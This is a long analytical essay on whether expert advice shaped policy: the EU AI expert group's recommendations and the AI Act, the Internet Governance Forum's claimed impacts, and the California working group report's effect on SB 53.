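No one seems to have published a count of how many of the June 2019 recommendations the EU adopted, and even the total depends on how they are counted. The Commission refers to 33 recommendations and ALLAI to more than 100, because each numbered item contains several requests. Four of the recommendations show the range of outcomes.

| Recommendation | Outcome in the AI Act |
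|---|---|
| Ban AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals | Mostly adopted. Article 5 bans social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, or to harm in an unrelated part of a person's life |
| Refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance | Partly adopted. Article 5 restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions, and bans building face databases by indiscriminate scraping. National security falls outside the act |
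| Regulate according to risk, with a precautionary approach to unacceptable risks | Adopted as the structure of the act |
| Make the ethics guidelines mandatory in the public sector | Not adopted. Recital 27 calls the principles non-binding |

The group's advice seems to explain the ban on social scoring, but China's plan for a social credit system could also explain it. Genicot, in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, finds that this plan, announced in 2014, four years before the group met, explicitly inspired the ban. European politicians could have wanted a ban without expert advice, and they gave up little by adopting one, since no EU government was running such a system.

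The ban on social scoring also changed after the group's work ended. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only scoring by or for public authorities. Catelijne Muller, an ALLAI founder and former member of the group, argued for a wider ban as rapporteur for the EESC, an EU advisory committee of employers, workers and other civil society organisations. Parliament and the Council extended the ban to companies, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the final version covers both governments and companies. Some of the group's influence may therefore have come from what its members did afterwards in other roles. Comparing the 2019 report with the 2021 proposal would miss that influence, and comparing it with the 2024 act could not separate Muller's contribution from everyone else's.

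The surveillance recommendation is harder to score because its wording is vague. The group warned that building a pervasive surveillance system would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels" (quoted in VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance*, 2019), and few governments would disagree. It also advised against "disproportionate" surveillance, but almost any limit on police cameras would satisfy that advice. A separate recommendation to counter commercial surveillance has no clear equivalent in the act.

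Risk-based regulation poses a different problem because the idea was not new. Gornet traces its use in EU digital law to the GDPR, which already required more from organisations whose use of personal data was riskier. The group's recommendations added a precautionary approach for applications with unacceptable risks. The Commission ignored this in the white paper, which had only two categories, high-risk and everything else. The 2021 proposal then included a category of prohibited uses. Officials may have come back to the group's advice or responded to the many critics of the white paper.

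Parts of the report also supported the case for less regulation. According to Wired-Gov's *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, the report advised against "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation" and then called for new regulation and oversight. If the Commission had stayed with voluntary codes, a researcher could have found passages that matched that decision too.

The group advised against giving AI systems legal personality, and the AI Act gives them none. In 2017 the European Parliament had suggested considering a legal status for robots in the long run, but AI and robotics experts attacked the idea in an open letter, and it had little support left by the time the group reported. A simple count of successful recommendations would include this one, and so credit the group with stopping something that was probably not going to happen.

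### The group's vocabulary

The strongest evidence of the group's influence is in the language of EU policy. Gornet credits the group with introducing the term "trustworthy AI", which the EU has used in its policy documents ever since. In the explanatory memorandum to the 2021 proposal, the Commission said it had derived the minimum requirements for high-risk systems from the group's guidelines. Such explicit acknowledgement is rare, and it makes the group's influence on those requirements easier to trace than that of most expert advice in the EU.

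But the Commission had a reason to advertise the connection, since the experts' backing made its proposal easier to defend. Palladino found that the Commission was already citing the guidelines in its Coordinated Plan on AI of December 2018, as a key to making Europe a global leader. The group did not finish them until four months later, so officials were relying on the guidelines before they could know what the final text would contain.

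Palladino concludes that the group influenced policymaking in the Commission, national governments and companies. The main evidence is that Commission documents and more than 12 national or international policy documents mention the group's guidelines, and that companies such as IBM and SAP endorsed them. This shows that the guidelines spread widely, but not that they changed anyone's decisions, just as some American agencies cite public comments without changing anything. The journal version, Palladino (2021), appeared 18 days before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so the study could not test the group's effect on the law. Palladino has since joined the forum that advises on the act, according to the Digital Constitutionalism Network's *Nicola Palladino appointed as a member of the AI Act Advisory Forum*.

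Some critics doubt that the group's main term, "trustworthy AI", means much. In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, a close analysis of the guidelines, the philosophers Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) call it an empty signifier, the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a phrase left open enough for people with conflicting aims to unite behind it. They don't consider the vagueness a mistake, since it allowed lawyers, ethicists and companies to join one political project.

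Critics object that industry's interpretation dominates the group's ethics guidelines. The guidelines assume that companies will keep developing AI and that ethics will deal with the consequences. The section on conflicts covers clashes between ethical principles but not between ethics and profit. The checklist addresses managers, who would be assessing their own products.

Members of the group have answered part of this criticism. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the Commission had not given the group the power to write binding rules, and Stamboliev and Christiaens accept the point. The criticism that the guidelines are empty also applies more to the label "trustworthy" than to the seven requirements. Companies can interpret the label however they like, but the law requires high-risk systems to have automatic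 logs.

The survival of the term "trustworthy AI" is weak evidence that advisers changed anything, because a vague term can last through years of negotiation when nobody needs to remove it. The term also changed its meaning. *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (Smuha et al., 2021) explains that the guidelines discussed only ethical and robust AI and left aside lawful AI, which the Commission's proposal then tried to define.

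### The decision to legislate

The Commission's position before the advice is unusually well known. In 2018 it preferred voluntary guidelines. In 2019, after the recommendations had come out, FERMA, a federation of European risk managers, reported in *The Ethics Guidelines* that it still understood the Commission to be cautious about regulation and to intend to proceed sector by sector. Two years later, the Commission proposed a binding law for all sectors. The group had asked for new legal safeguards, which may have contributed to the change.

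The main rival explanation is a change of leadership. A few weeks after the group published its recommendations, Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, promised legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI. She had needed Parliament's votes, and many of its members wanted digital rules. She may also have heard of the group's report. Smuha and Yeung write that "we will never know" whether the report was a catalyst. They had more reason than most to claim credit, which makes their caution more credible, but they are also critical of the act and may not want to be credited with it.

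Parliament also pressed for a law, and in October 2020 it adopted a resolution on the ethics of AI with a complete draft regulation attached. Gornet considers this draft the origin of what became the AI Act, although the Commission changed it considerably. The draft relied on some of the same principles as the group, such as human oversight, transparency and non-discrimination. Parliament may have passed on the group's ideas, or reached them through the same public debate.

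The European Commission's *Impact assessment*, its official justification for the act, doesn't establish whether the group influenced the proposal. It builds on the white paper's "ecosystem of trust" and compares five options, from a voluntary label to strict rules for all AI. It rejects separate laws for each sector, partly because they could contradict one another. Gornet noticed that the option closest to the final proposal takes up 14 pages, while no other takes up more than five, and suspects that officials never seriously considered the alternatives. If so, they had chosen before they wrote the assessment, and any evidence of the group's effect on that choice would be in earlier internal papers.

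### The content of the rules

Even if von der Leyen's promise made a law likely, the group could have shaped its contents. One rough test is to ask which requirements officials would probably have written without the group's advice. EU product-safety law already included risk management, technical documentation and checks before a product goes on sale. The GDPR already protected privacy, required impact assessments for risky uses of personal data, and provided some safeguards against fully automated decisions.

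Palladino reports that the Commission, in its white paper, used feedback from the trial of the group's checklist and concluded that existing law already covered most of the seven requirements. It saw a need for new duties on training data, record-keeping and human oversight, but only for high-risk uses. The articles on those subjects are therefore the most likely to reflect the group's substantive influence, but this is uncertain because the members' earlier statements of principles and many other ethics charters asked for similar things. Gornet collected 436 such charters and found that some principles had spread through the whole field.

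The Commission, rather than the group, made the most important design choice, which was to regulate AI as a product. Gornet notes that the experts proposed a risk-based approach but did not suggest product regulation. Smuha and Yeung criticise the Commission's proposal for treating AI systems like toys or fertilisers, letting most providers assess their own compliance, and giving no rights to the people the systems affect. The group had asked for effective means of redress, and Parliament later secured some, including a right to complain to an authority. The final text also includes a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

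By contrast, the Council's amendments, which Parliament largely accepted, let a provider decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list does not pose a high risk, and so avoid most of the requirements. This reduces the effect of the group's advice without changing the wording of the articles that resemble it.

Measuring how much of the advice became law also does not capture what the group left out, because a government could have adopted all 33 recommendations without addressing those omissions. In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020), Michael Veale, a law scholar at University College London, argued that the recommendations neglected who holds power in the information economy and who controls its infrastructure. He also criticised how the group framed the problem and whose expertise it drew on.

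The group's clearest substantive influence may have been on the requirement to assess how AI systems affect fundamental rights. Its guidelines asked for these assessments, and its June recommendations suggested making them compulsory. The Commission left them out of its 2021 proposal, but Parliament added the duty in 2023 and, according to Gornet, copied the group's key requirements unchanged into the list of criteria. The final negotiators removed the list but kept the duty, mainly for public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Other organisations had also called for such assessments, so Parliament might have added them without the group, but it would have needed a different list of criteria.

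## Has the Internet Governance Forum changed any rules?

Unlike the High-Level Expert Group on AI, the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) rarely produces a list of recommendations that researchers can compare with a law, because its participants don't negotiate a joint text. Its supporters still credit it with new internet infrastructure in Africa, licences for community-run networks in Latin America, the end of American oversight of domain names, and rules on harmful content. In one case, a regulator cited a manual written by a group within the IGF. Nobody seems to have shown what any of the authorities would have done without the IGF.

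### A mandate to discuss

Governments created the Forum at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit that ended in Tunis in 2005. They had been arguing over the United States' oversight of the domain name system, which turns names such as un.org into numerical addresses. Some proposals called for a global oversight body, but the summit's final text, the Tunis Agenda, called instead for a "new forum for multi-stakeholder policy dialogue", in which companies, engineers and campaigners take part alongside governments.

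Under paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda, the Internet Governance Forum is to discuss public policy on the internet, connect the organisations that deal with it, and advise on making access cheaper and more available in developing countries. It may make recommendations "where appropriate". Under paragraph 77, it has no oversight function, does not replace existing institutions, cannot make binding decisions, and plays no part in running the internet day to day.

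Observers disagreed about these limits from the start. A writer on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice joked that paragraph 77 left the Forum "limited to blowing hot air" and that both sides could declare victory. BTW Media's *The Tunis Agenda's Paragraph 72 and the Forum That Could Not Decide* is more sympathetic and treats the limits as part of the original design. On this view, the limits protected existing institutions' powers and kept the Forum open, because nobody had to fight over binding decisions.

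The 2023 annual meeting, in Kyoto, had 9,279 participants from 178 countries, on site or online. An advisory group of about 40 people plans the programme, and volunteers run more than 180 national and regional forums on the same model. Between meetings, participants with a shared interest work in "dynamic coalitions", some of which write reports and manuals.

The Forum publishes "Messages" after each annual meeting. In *Beyond permanence*, Cassa and Esterhuysen (2026) describe these as extracts picked overnight from workshop organisers' submissions, and consider the process inadequate for influencing policy. Esterhuysen is a former chair of the Forum's advisory group. To trace a recommendation, a researcher must usually choose either one of these extracts or a coalition's report, neither of which participants as a whole have agreed to.

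### The largest study

*Net Effects* (Caeiro, Zsiboracs and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to establish what the Forum has achieved. The British government commissioned it. The DNS Research Federation (2024), the British non-profit that published it, expected it to inform the UN's 2025 review of the Forum's mandate. One of its seven authors, Chris Buckridge, also co-chaired the advisory group's working group on strategy.

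Caeiro and colleagues interviewed 48 people, mostly in person at the Kyoto meeting. They chose people who had attended at least two annual meetings or had led work on internet governance for years, and gave priority to those with leadership roles. The interviewees included two members of the Forum's own secretariat and staff from ICANN, Microsoft and several governments. By contrast, more than half of attendees in a typical year are newcomers. The sample also excluded officials who had written internet rules without attending the Forum.

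The interviews therefore measure the influence attributed to the Forum by people who know it well and mostly want it to continue. The researchers asked them for success stories, for one thing the Forum could do better, and for what they would miss if it ended, but not for cases where the Forum had tried and failed to change a policy.

On a five-point scale, 93% of respondents gave 4 or 5 to extending the mandate. Only 70% did so for the statement that they could think of at least one useful policy impact on their region or stakeholder group. That statement was easy to agree with, since the researchers' examples of policy impact included access to knowledge and training. Many of these experienced participants evidently valued the Forum for reasons other than its effect on policy.

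The other half of the study is a computer analysis of 1,548 documents (about 12 million words), mainly workshop proposals, transcripts and reports from the Forum and its regional offshoots. The researchers grouped common phrases into 29 themes and counted how often each theme appeared each year. The counts are a good record of what people discussed, but they can't show an effect on rules because the researchers did not compare the documents with the text of any law.

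The charts by Caeiro and colleagues show that world events are a likely confounder. Talk of the pandemic began in 2020, and mentions of disinformation jumped in 2017, after a year of contested elections. The researchers reasonably count this as responsiveness. But the same events also pushed governments to act, so a busy year of workshops may have had no effect on the rules that followed.

The researchers used their judgement to sort the cases into direct impact, where they found strong evidence that the Forum had influenced an outcome, and indirect impact, where it contributed along with other causes. They had no comparison case, such as a similar country without a national forum, so even the evidence for direct impact depends on the order of events and on what interviewees remembered.

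### Internet exchange points in Africa

An internet exchange point is a place where local networks pass traffic directly to one another. Without one, an email between two offices in the same city may travel through another continent, which is slow and expensive.

Caeiro and colleagues call the Forum a key driver of the growth in African internet exchange points, from about 12 in 2007 to 53 in 2023. They describe this as a fivefold increase, but 53 is about 4.4 times 12. The figure of 12 appears to come from an interviewee's memory. The later counts of 19 in 2010 and 46 in 2020 are more reliable.

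People at the Forum often discussed internet exchange points, which appeared in the official summary of the annual meeting in eight of the nine years from 2008 to 2016. The discussion then moved to regional forums, where people talked about funding, and to national ones, where competing operators talked with regulators about licences. The most specific link is a regional organiser who used the Forum process to apply for a grant to develop exchange points, and got it.

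Funding and demand could explain much of the growth in internet exchange points. The African Union ran its own programme to build them, and Luxembourg and an EU–Africa trust fund supported such work. Internet use was also growing quickly, which gave operators more local traffic to exchange and more reason to save on international links. Kenya's exchange opened in 2000, six years before the Forum first met.

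Caeiro and colleagues mapped both the 36 African countries with an exchange point and the developing countries with a national forum. They could have used these data for a better test, by checking whether countries that started a forum early got an exchange point sooner than similar neighbours. Such a result would still need careful interpretation, because the engineers who want an exchange point are often the same people who start a national forum.

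### Licences for community networks

Residents own and run community networks, usually in places where commercial operators see no profit. Regulators can make these networks easy or almost impossible to run, because a network may need a licence and permission to use radio frequencies.

After discussions at the 2015 annual meeting, participants formed the Dynamic Coalition on Community Connectivity, which later produced a manual on building community networks. Brazil's telecoms regulator, Anatel, cited the manual when it announced its recognition of these networks in 2020. This is the clearest documentary link in the study, since a reader can check both Anatel's page and the manual. But to show that the manual influenced Anatel, someone would have to compare it with the regulator's earlier plans.

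The evidence is weaker for the four countries that Caeiro and colleagues name in their summary. Argentina, Bolivia and Mexico have each introduced an operator licence for community networks, and Kenya has committed to support about 100 networks with money set aside for widening access. Argentina's regulator also spoke at the 2018 meeting about radio frequencies for rural areas, but it may have been announcing a decision it had already made. Mexico's telecoms law had provided for community and indigenous operators since 2014, before the coalition existed, so the coalition can't be responsible for it. Earlier Forum discussions could have mattered, since the subject had been on the agenda since 2008.

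It is also unclear how much credit the Forum deserves. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital-rights groups, led much of the work with a Mexican organisation, Rhizomatica, and Canadian and Swedish development agencies funded it. One interviewee said that visibility at the Forum attracted donors, whose money made more work possible. That is plausible, but well-funded campaigners might have persuaded the same regulators without the Forum.

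### The handover of the naming functions

The naming functions, known as the IANA functions, include keeping the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .fr. ICANN did this work under a contract with the US government. In March 2014 the government announced it would give up its role if the internet community produced an acceptable plan, and the handover took effect on 30 September 2016.

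Caeiro and colleagues class this as indirect impact. They argue that the Forum softened entrenched views by letting people test ideas without committing themselves, whereas formal talks between governments had made the dispute worse. Their documentary evidence is a count of how often "IANA" appears in the Forum's annual reports. The count peaks in 2014 and 2016, and then the term disappears, which they read as a sign that everyone accepted the result. But the mentions would also have stopped if the issue had been settled without the Forum's help.

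The interviews are more useful. One person from a North American government described listening to people at the Forum and said this "was reflected in policy recommendations". That is a first-hand account from someone close to the decision, but it doesn't identify which recommendation changed.

Other causes can explain why the United States gave up its oversight of the domain name system when it did. In 2012 it and 55 other countries walked out of negotiations on a telecoms treaty or refused to sign it, partly over who should govern the internet. The next year, Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance made the US role harder to defend. Working groups convened by ICANN wrote the plan for the handover and published drafts and records of their discussions. A researcher could use these to check whether positions changed after the Forum's meetings in September 2014 and November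 2015.

### Online harms

The timing of events weakens several of the claims about the Forum's influence on harmful content. One interviewee, who worked for a technology company, said the Forum's most tangible impact was on the evolution of the Christchurch Call and of an industry body that counters terrorist content. The Call is a voluntary pledge by governments and technology companies, made after the 2019 attacks on two mosques in New Zealand. The interviewee pointed particularly to talks at the Forum's November 2019 meeting in Berlin. Governments had launched the Call that May, so the talks could have affected only its implementation.

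The order of events fits the claim about Brazil better. Members of its parliament attended the Berlin meeting and heard about European plans to regulate platforms. One interviewee said that an author of Brazil's 2020 "fake news" bill was among them, and that the parliamentarians invited the interviewee's group to early meetings on the draft. But Brazil's Congress had opened an inquiry into fake news before the meeting, so lawmakers were already working on the problem. The bill had not become law when *Net Effects* appeared.

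An interviewee said that work at the Forum on online violence against women had made platforms and governments more aware of the issue and had "initiated or supported" legislation, some of it problematic. The study does not name any of these laws.

Caeiro and colleagues link India's 2016 ban on Free Basics, a Facebook service that offered free access to selected websites, to discussions at the Forum. But the session they give as an example took place two years later, in 2018. Before the ban, Indian campaigners had sent the regulator more than a million emails about equal treatment of internet traffic. That campaign is a much more direct explanation for the ban.

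### Forums closer to a government

National and regional forums may be better places to look for influence, because a particular ministry often attends. An interviewee told Caeiro and colleagues that Uganda's ministry presented its planned computer laws at the national forum in 2009 and 2010 and took comments from participants. The ministry could change the draft, so comparing it with the laws Uganda passed would show whether the text changed in the ways participants wanted. Caeiro and colleagues did not make this comparison.

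Participants in the Caribbean forum went further in 2009 by drawing up a regional policy framework that made recommendations and listed who should carry out each one. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union, an intergovernmental body, had helped convene the forum in 2005, before the global Forum first met. Because the Caribbean forum works much like an ordinary advisory body, researchers could count how many of its recommendations governments adopted.

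### What the Forum's supporters found

The Caribbean example also appears in ICANN and the Internet Society's *Footprints of 20 Years of the Internet Governance Forum* (2025). Both organisations have a stake in the Forum. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access, has funded the Forum since it began, according to its *Making the Most of the Internet Governance Forum* (2026). The two organisations published their report while the UN was preparing to review the Forum's mandate. Internet Society staff presented that review in *Launch of New Report on IGF Impact* (2025) as part of a contest between open governance and government-led control. ICANN would probably lose authority under government-led control.

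They are nevertheless more careful about claiming influence for the Forum than many of their readers. They admit that its impact is "difficult to trace", because other people carry out its ideas elsewhere. For most subjects, they describe a problem, list the Forum's sessions on it, and report what has happened since. On the naming functions, they list sessions from 2007 to 2015 and then describe the handover without claiming that the sessions led to it, although ICANN was at the centre of the handover and had good reason to claim more.

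Readers may still connect the sessions with the results because the report places them side by side. For example, it mentions that 93% of top-level domains now use DNSSEC, a technique that protects domain-name lookups from forgery, compared with 66% of country-code domains such as .fr. ICANN's contracts require operators of newer generic domains to use DNSSEC, but ICANN can't impose this on countries. Both kinds of operator could attend the same sessions, so the contracts are a more likely reason for the difference than the sessions.

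The claims also become stronger with repetition. ICANN and the Internet Society report that African exchange points rose from 19 to 46 over ten years and say that discussions at the Forum contributed. InternetNZ, which manages New Zealand's .nz domain, goes further in *Footprints of 20 Years of the Internet Governance Forum*, writing: "This growth came from sharing ideas at IGF sessions." The IGF Secretariat's *IGF Achievements and Impact (2005–2025)* also uses the naming functions, exchange points and community networks as its case studies. Repeating the same three cases across several reports adds no independent evidence, though it may make them look well established.

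There doesn't seem to be an academic study by researchers with no role in the Forum that traces a particular rule to it. Cassa and Esterhuysen, both insiders in the field, were still asking for a comprehensive independent assessment in April 2026. They write that some earlier evaluations "come across as promotional material".

### Permanence and the problem of measuring

The Forum's mandate used to need periodic renewal, so its supporters had good reason to collect success stories before each deadline. UN members extended it for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015. On 17 December 2025, governments made the Forum permanent in the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). They also called for more participation by governments of developing countries, stronger links with other UN processes, and stable funding.

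The Forum's permanence removes some of the incentive to exaggerate, but also some of the pressure to find out what works. Cassa and Esterhuysen warn that it could entrench existing weaknesses. They call follow-up a critical gap because the Forum has few ways to ensure that anyone takes up its ideas, and little beyond attendance figures to measure results by.

Cassa and Esterhuysen's main proposal is that the advisory group commit to one or two policy issues for two or three years, each tied to a decision that some authority is due to make. National forums and coalitions would work on the issue, and the secretariat would turn the results into short briefs for the officials concerned. The Forum could then ask those officials whether they had received and used the briefs. Jordan Carter, of the organisation that manages Australia's .au domain, suggested age limits for social media as a first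 subject. Cassa and Esterhuysen wanted a pilot at the 2026 meeting, which APC (2026) reports will take place in Nairobi and online from 14 to 18 December.

This would be a large improvement, because it would produce a document with a named recipient and a date. But it would mainly measure whether officials used the briefs. To measure whether the briefs changed anything, someone would also have to record the ministry's position before each brief arrived.

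The briefs may also set out different views without claiming consensus. That suits the Forum, but a document that presents four options will match almost any decision. A researcher would have to look instead for changes in the official's reasoning, or for an option the ministry had not considered before.

Cassa and Esterhuysen also suggest mapping the Forum's work onto the UN's digital goals, to make its contribution "visible and traceable". Those goals are broad enough that almost any session would fit one of them, so the map would show which subjects the Forum had covered but not what had changed.

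### Judging a forum without powers

Many participants think the Forum shouldn't be judged by whether it changes rules. Several of Caeiro and colleagues' interviewees valued it because it produces no negotiated text. Officials speak more freely when nobody will hold them to their words, and people from small countries can meet experts and companies they would otherwise struggle to reach. Requiring participants to agree on recommendations would make the Forum easier to evaluate, but it would probably also make them more guarded, which could damage what the Forum does best.

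The mandate supports this argument. Most of paragraph 72 calls for participants to discuss, exchange information and build skills, and none of it calls for them to change laws. Attendance, the spread of national forums and the variety of countries represented are fair measures of much of this activity, and *Net Effects* documents them well. Weiss's idea of enlightenment, in which research slowly changes how officials see a problem, also fits a discussion forum better than a search for borrowed clauses does.

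But the supporters who make this argument often claim that the Forum has influenced policy as well. Claims that it helped make the naming handover possible, or caused exchange points to multiply, are about cause and effect and need the same evidence as any other such claim. The Forum's lack of formal powers explains why that evidence is hard to find, but it does not make the claims more likely to be true.

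One private-sector interviewee called the Forum a good "containment box" because companies can discuss subjects such as content moderation there before regulators take them up. These discussions might improve a later rule, but they might also help companies delay or weaken it. The success stories leave out this second effect, and a search for laws that the Forum inspired would miss it.

Learning can also be tested. Several organisations pay for people to attend the annual meeting or a school of internet governance. When they have more suitable applicants than they can fund, they could allocate the last places by lottery, then compare what the winners and losers know, whom they work with and what they propose at home a few years later. This would show whether attending changes the people who go on to write laws, though it would not prove that the Forum had changed a particular law.

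## Did expert reports change AI law in the United States?

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, allows a better before-and-after comparison than the EU's AI Act. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned an expert report on the subject, and dated copies of the bill exist from before and after the report. The final law contains much of what the experts favoured, but the bill's author had proposed most of it the year before. The report probably did more to make the ideas acceptable to the governor than to supply them.

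The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the second American case, gave Congress draft legal text along with its recommendations. Both cases concern legislatures, so they are only indirect evidence of how regulators treat advice.

### From one bill to the next

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire independent auditors. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

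Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message he agreed that California needed safety rules but wanted them based on evidence about where the technology was heading. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked three people to lead an expert working group: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

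Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 and amended it on 27 February, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The main events after that were:

- 18 March: the working group published a draft report.
- 17 June: it published the final report.
- 8 July: an amended SB 53 included safety protocols and incident reporting.
- 16 July: an Assembly committee added independent audits.
- 5 September: a further set of amendments went into print, and the audits were gone.
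- 29 September: Newsom signed the bill.

AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) is an archived copy of SB 53 dated 5 March, before the draft report. The table compares it with the vetoed bill, the final report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and the enacted law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

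| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in early March 2025 | Final report, June 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, including contractors | In favour, with contractors an open question | Yes, but only for employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Published safety frameworks | Detailed protocols, with duties to act on them | None | In favour of public disclosure | Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it |
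| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | None | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public may also report |
| Third-party assessment | Annual independent audits | None | In favour, with legal protection for outside researchers | No audits. Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
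| Public computing cluster | A plan for one | A plan for one | No recommendation | A plan for one, if the state budgets for it |

### What the report could have added

Whistleblower protection and the computing cluster were in the bill before the working group published anything, so its report can't be the reason they were included. The group gave no advice on a computing cluster, and it classed comments about researchers' access to computing power as outside its scope.

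Legislators did not add safety frameworks and incident reporting to the bill immediately after the draft report. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysed the bill for a hearing on 8 April, three weeks after the draft. At that point the bill still covered only whistleblowers and the cluster, and the committee had received no timely opposition. Both provisions were in the text by 8 July, three weeks after the final report.

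The timing is consistent with influence, but both provisions had already been in SB 1047, so Wiener didn't need experts to think of them. He may have held them back until the governor's own advisers had endorsed something similar, in which case the report affected only whether and when they returned. Another rule suggests that SB 53 drew on the older bill. According to the California Legislature's floor analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill as of 2 September also required operators of computing clusters to collect information about their customers, as SB 1047 had. That requirement was dropped before SB 53 became law.

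New York offers a rough comparison. In June 2025, days before the California group's final report, both houses of its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which also required safety protocols and incident reports. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* traces both SB 53 and the RAISE Act to SB 1047. New York's legislators could have read the California draft, but they evidently didn't need the final report to pass a similar bill. California's legislators passed SB 1047 in 2024 without a report, but the governor vetoed it, so any large effect of the report was probably on what he would sign.

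The report may also have affected the form of the rules. SB 1047 would have regulated how developers behaved, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to write down what they do, publish it and follow it. Bommasani and colleagues built their advice around transparency, so this change is consistent with the report, but it is also consistent with the veto of SB 1047 and with what the industry wanted.

Two details are easier to credit to the group. The law gives the public a channel to report incidents, which follows the group's advice to combine compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. It also sets out how the state should revise its definitions of who the law covers.

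### Audits came and went

Independent audits are the clearest example of the report changing the bill, though the change mattered little in the end. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the 16 July hearing, noted that the bill didn't yet address a key element of the report and quoted several paragraphs of the group's case for third-party assessment. Wiener agreed to require annual audits by independent firms, starting in 2030.

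The evidence here is unusually good because it includes an earlier text without the provision, a document that cites the report as a reason for adding it, and the revised text. The delay to 2030 can also be traced to people who commented on the group's draft and warned that the auditing industry was immature. The group summarised this warning in its final report, and the committee quoted the summary when it explained the delay.

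But the report was not the only possible cause. The committee also noted that SB 1047 and the RAISE Act included audit provisions. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wrote two of the other AI auditing bills the committee listed, so she may well have wanted audits in SB 53 regardless of the report.

The requirement lasted less than two months. The same committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), puts it first in a list of things removed "to address opposition concerns". Other changes on the list:

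- The revenue above which a company counts as a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- Developers' assessments of risks from models they use internally would go to the state's emergency services office in confidential summaries, instead of being published.

Whether the law moved towards the report therefore depends on which earlier bill is the starting point. The law has two provisions the group favoured that were not in the bill of early March, but it lacks one that was in the bill after the July hearing. It is weaker than SB 1047 on nearly everything.

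The group had described its approach as "trust but verify", and wrote that transparency is often insufficient without some way to check what companies disclose. The law relies mainly on trusting those disclosures. Large developers must say how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any. The law also lacks the legal protection the group favoured for independent researchers, whom companies can ban from their services for testing models without permission.

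One of the concessions to opponents brought the law closer to the report. The July draft required developers to report any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), but the final law requires this only if somebody dies or is injured. The group had advised starting with a narrow definition so that trivial reports wouldn't obscure serious ones. Anyone counting adopted recommendations would credit the experts with this change, although the committee attributed it to the opposition.

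### Both sides quoted the report

The revenue threshold is an example of how much the report left open to interpretation. In July the committee quoted the group's view that computing power alone is a poor way to decide whom to regulate. Wiener agreed to add a second test, annual revenue above $100 million. The committee linked that figure to a recent proposal by the AI company Anthropic.

By September the threshold was $500 million, and three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected by quoting the same report. The expert group had cautioned against generic thresholds based on a developer's size, because small firms can build risky models, and had given the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The quotation was accurate, but the expert group had also written that exemptions for small businesses may be appropriate if the aim is to protect start-ups, which was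 the committee's stated reason.

Newsom had made a similar objection in his veto message a year earlier, when he complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. He then signed a law that applies only to models above a very high level of computing power and places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The law kept an approach that both the experts and the governor had doubted. A wish to spare smaller companies explains the threshold better than their stated views do.

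### Borrowed wording

A text-reuse program would find a strong link between the report and the law, but mostly in the law's opening findings, which, like the AI Act's recitals, impose no duties. Several findings repeat the group's principles almost word for word. One principle in the report lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency". The legislature's version leaves out third-party evaluations.

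The July text already omitted third-party evaluations from that sentence, even as the committee was adding the audits. Other findings became softer between July and September. "There is growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks became "there is concern", and a reference to "current information deficits", taken from the report, disappeared. Each of these edits moves the text away from what the group wrote, though they would barely change a similarity score.

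The most convincing evidence of borrowing is in one of the law's operative clauses. Bommasani and colleagues listed three practical considerations for choosing a threshold: how early a developer can know that it is covered, how easily anyone can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can verify it. The law lists nearly the same three considerations, in the same order, for the officials who review its definitions, so another source seems unlikely.

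Even so, the clause lost most of its force. The July version of the bill would have let the attorney general use these criteria to change the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, with its first report due by 1 January 2027. The group had wanted thresholds that the state could update quickly, but the law added another source of advice, which lawmakers can reject.

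### How the group handled comments on its draft

The working group itself received advice. Two dozen named experts reviewed the draft, and more than 60 individuals and organisations responded to an online form. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the responses.

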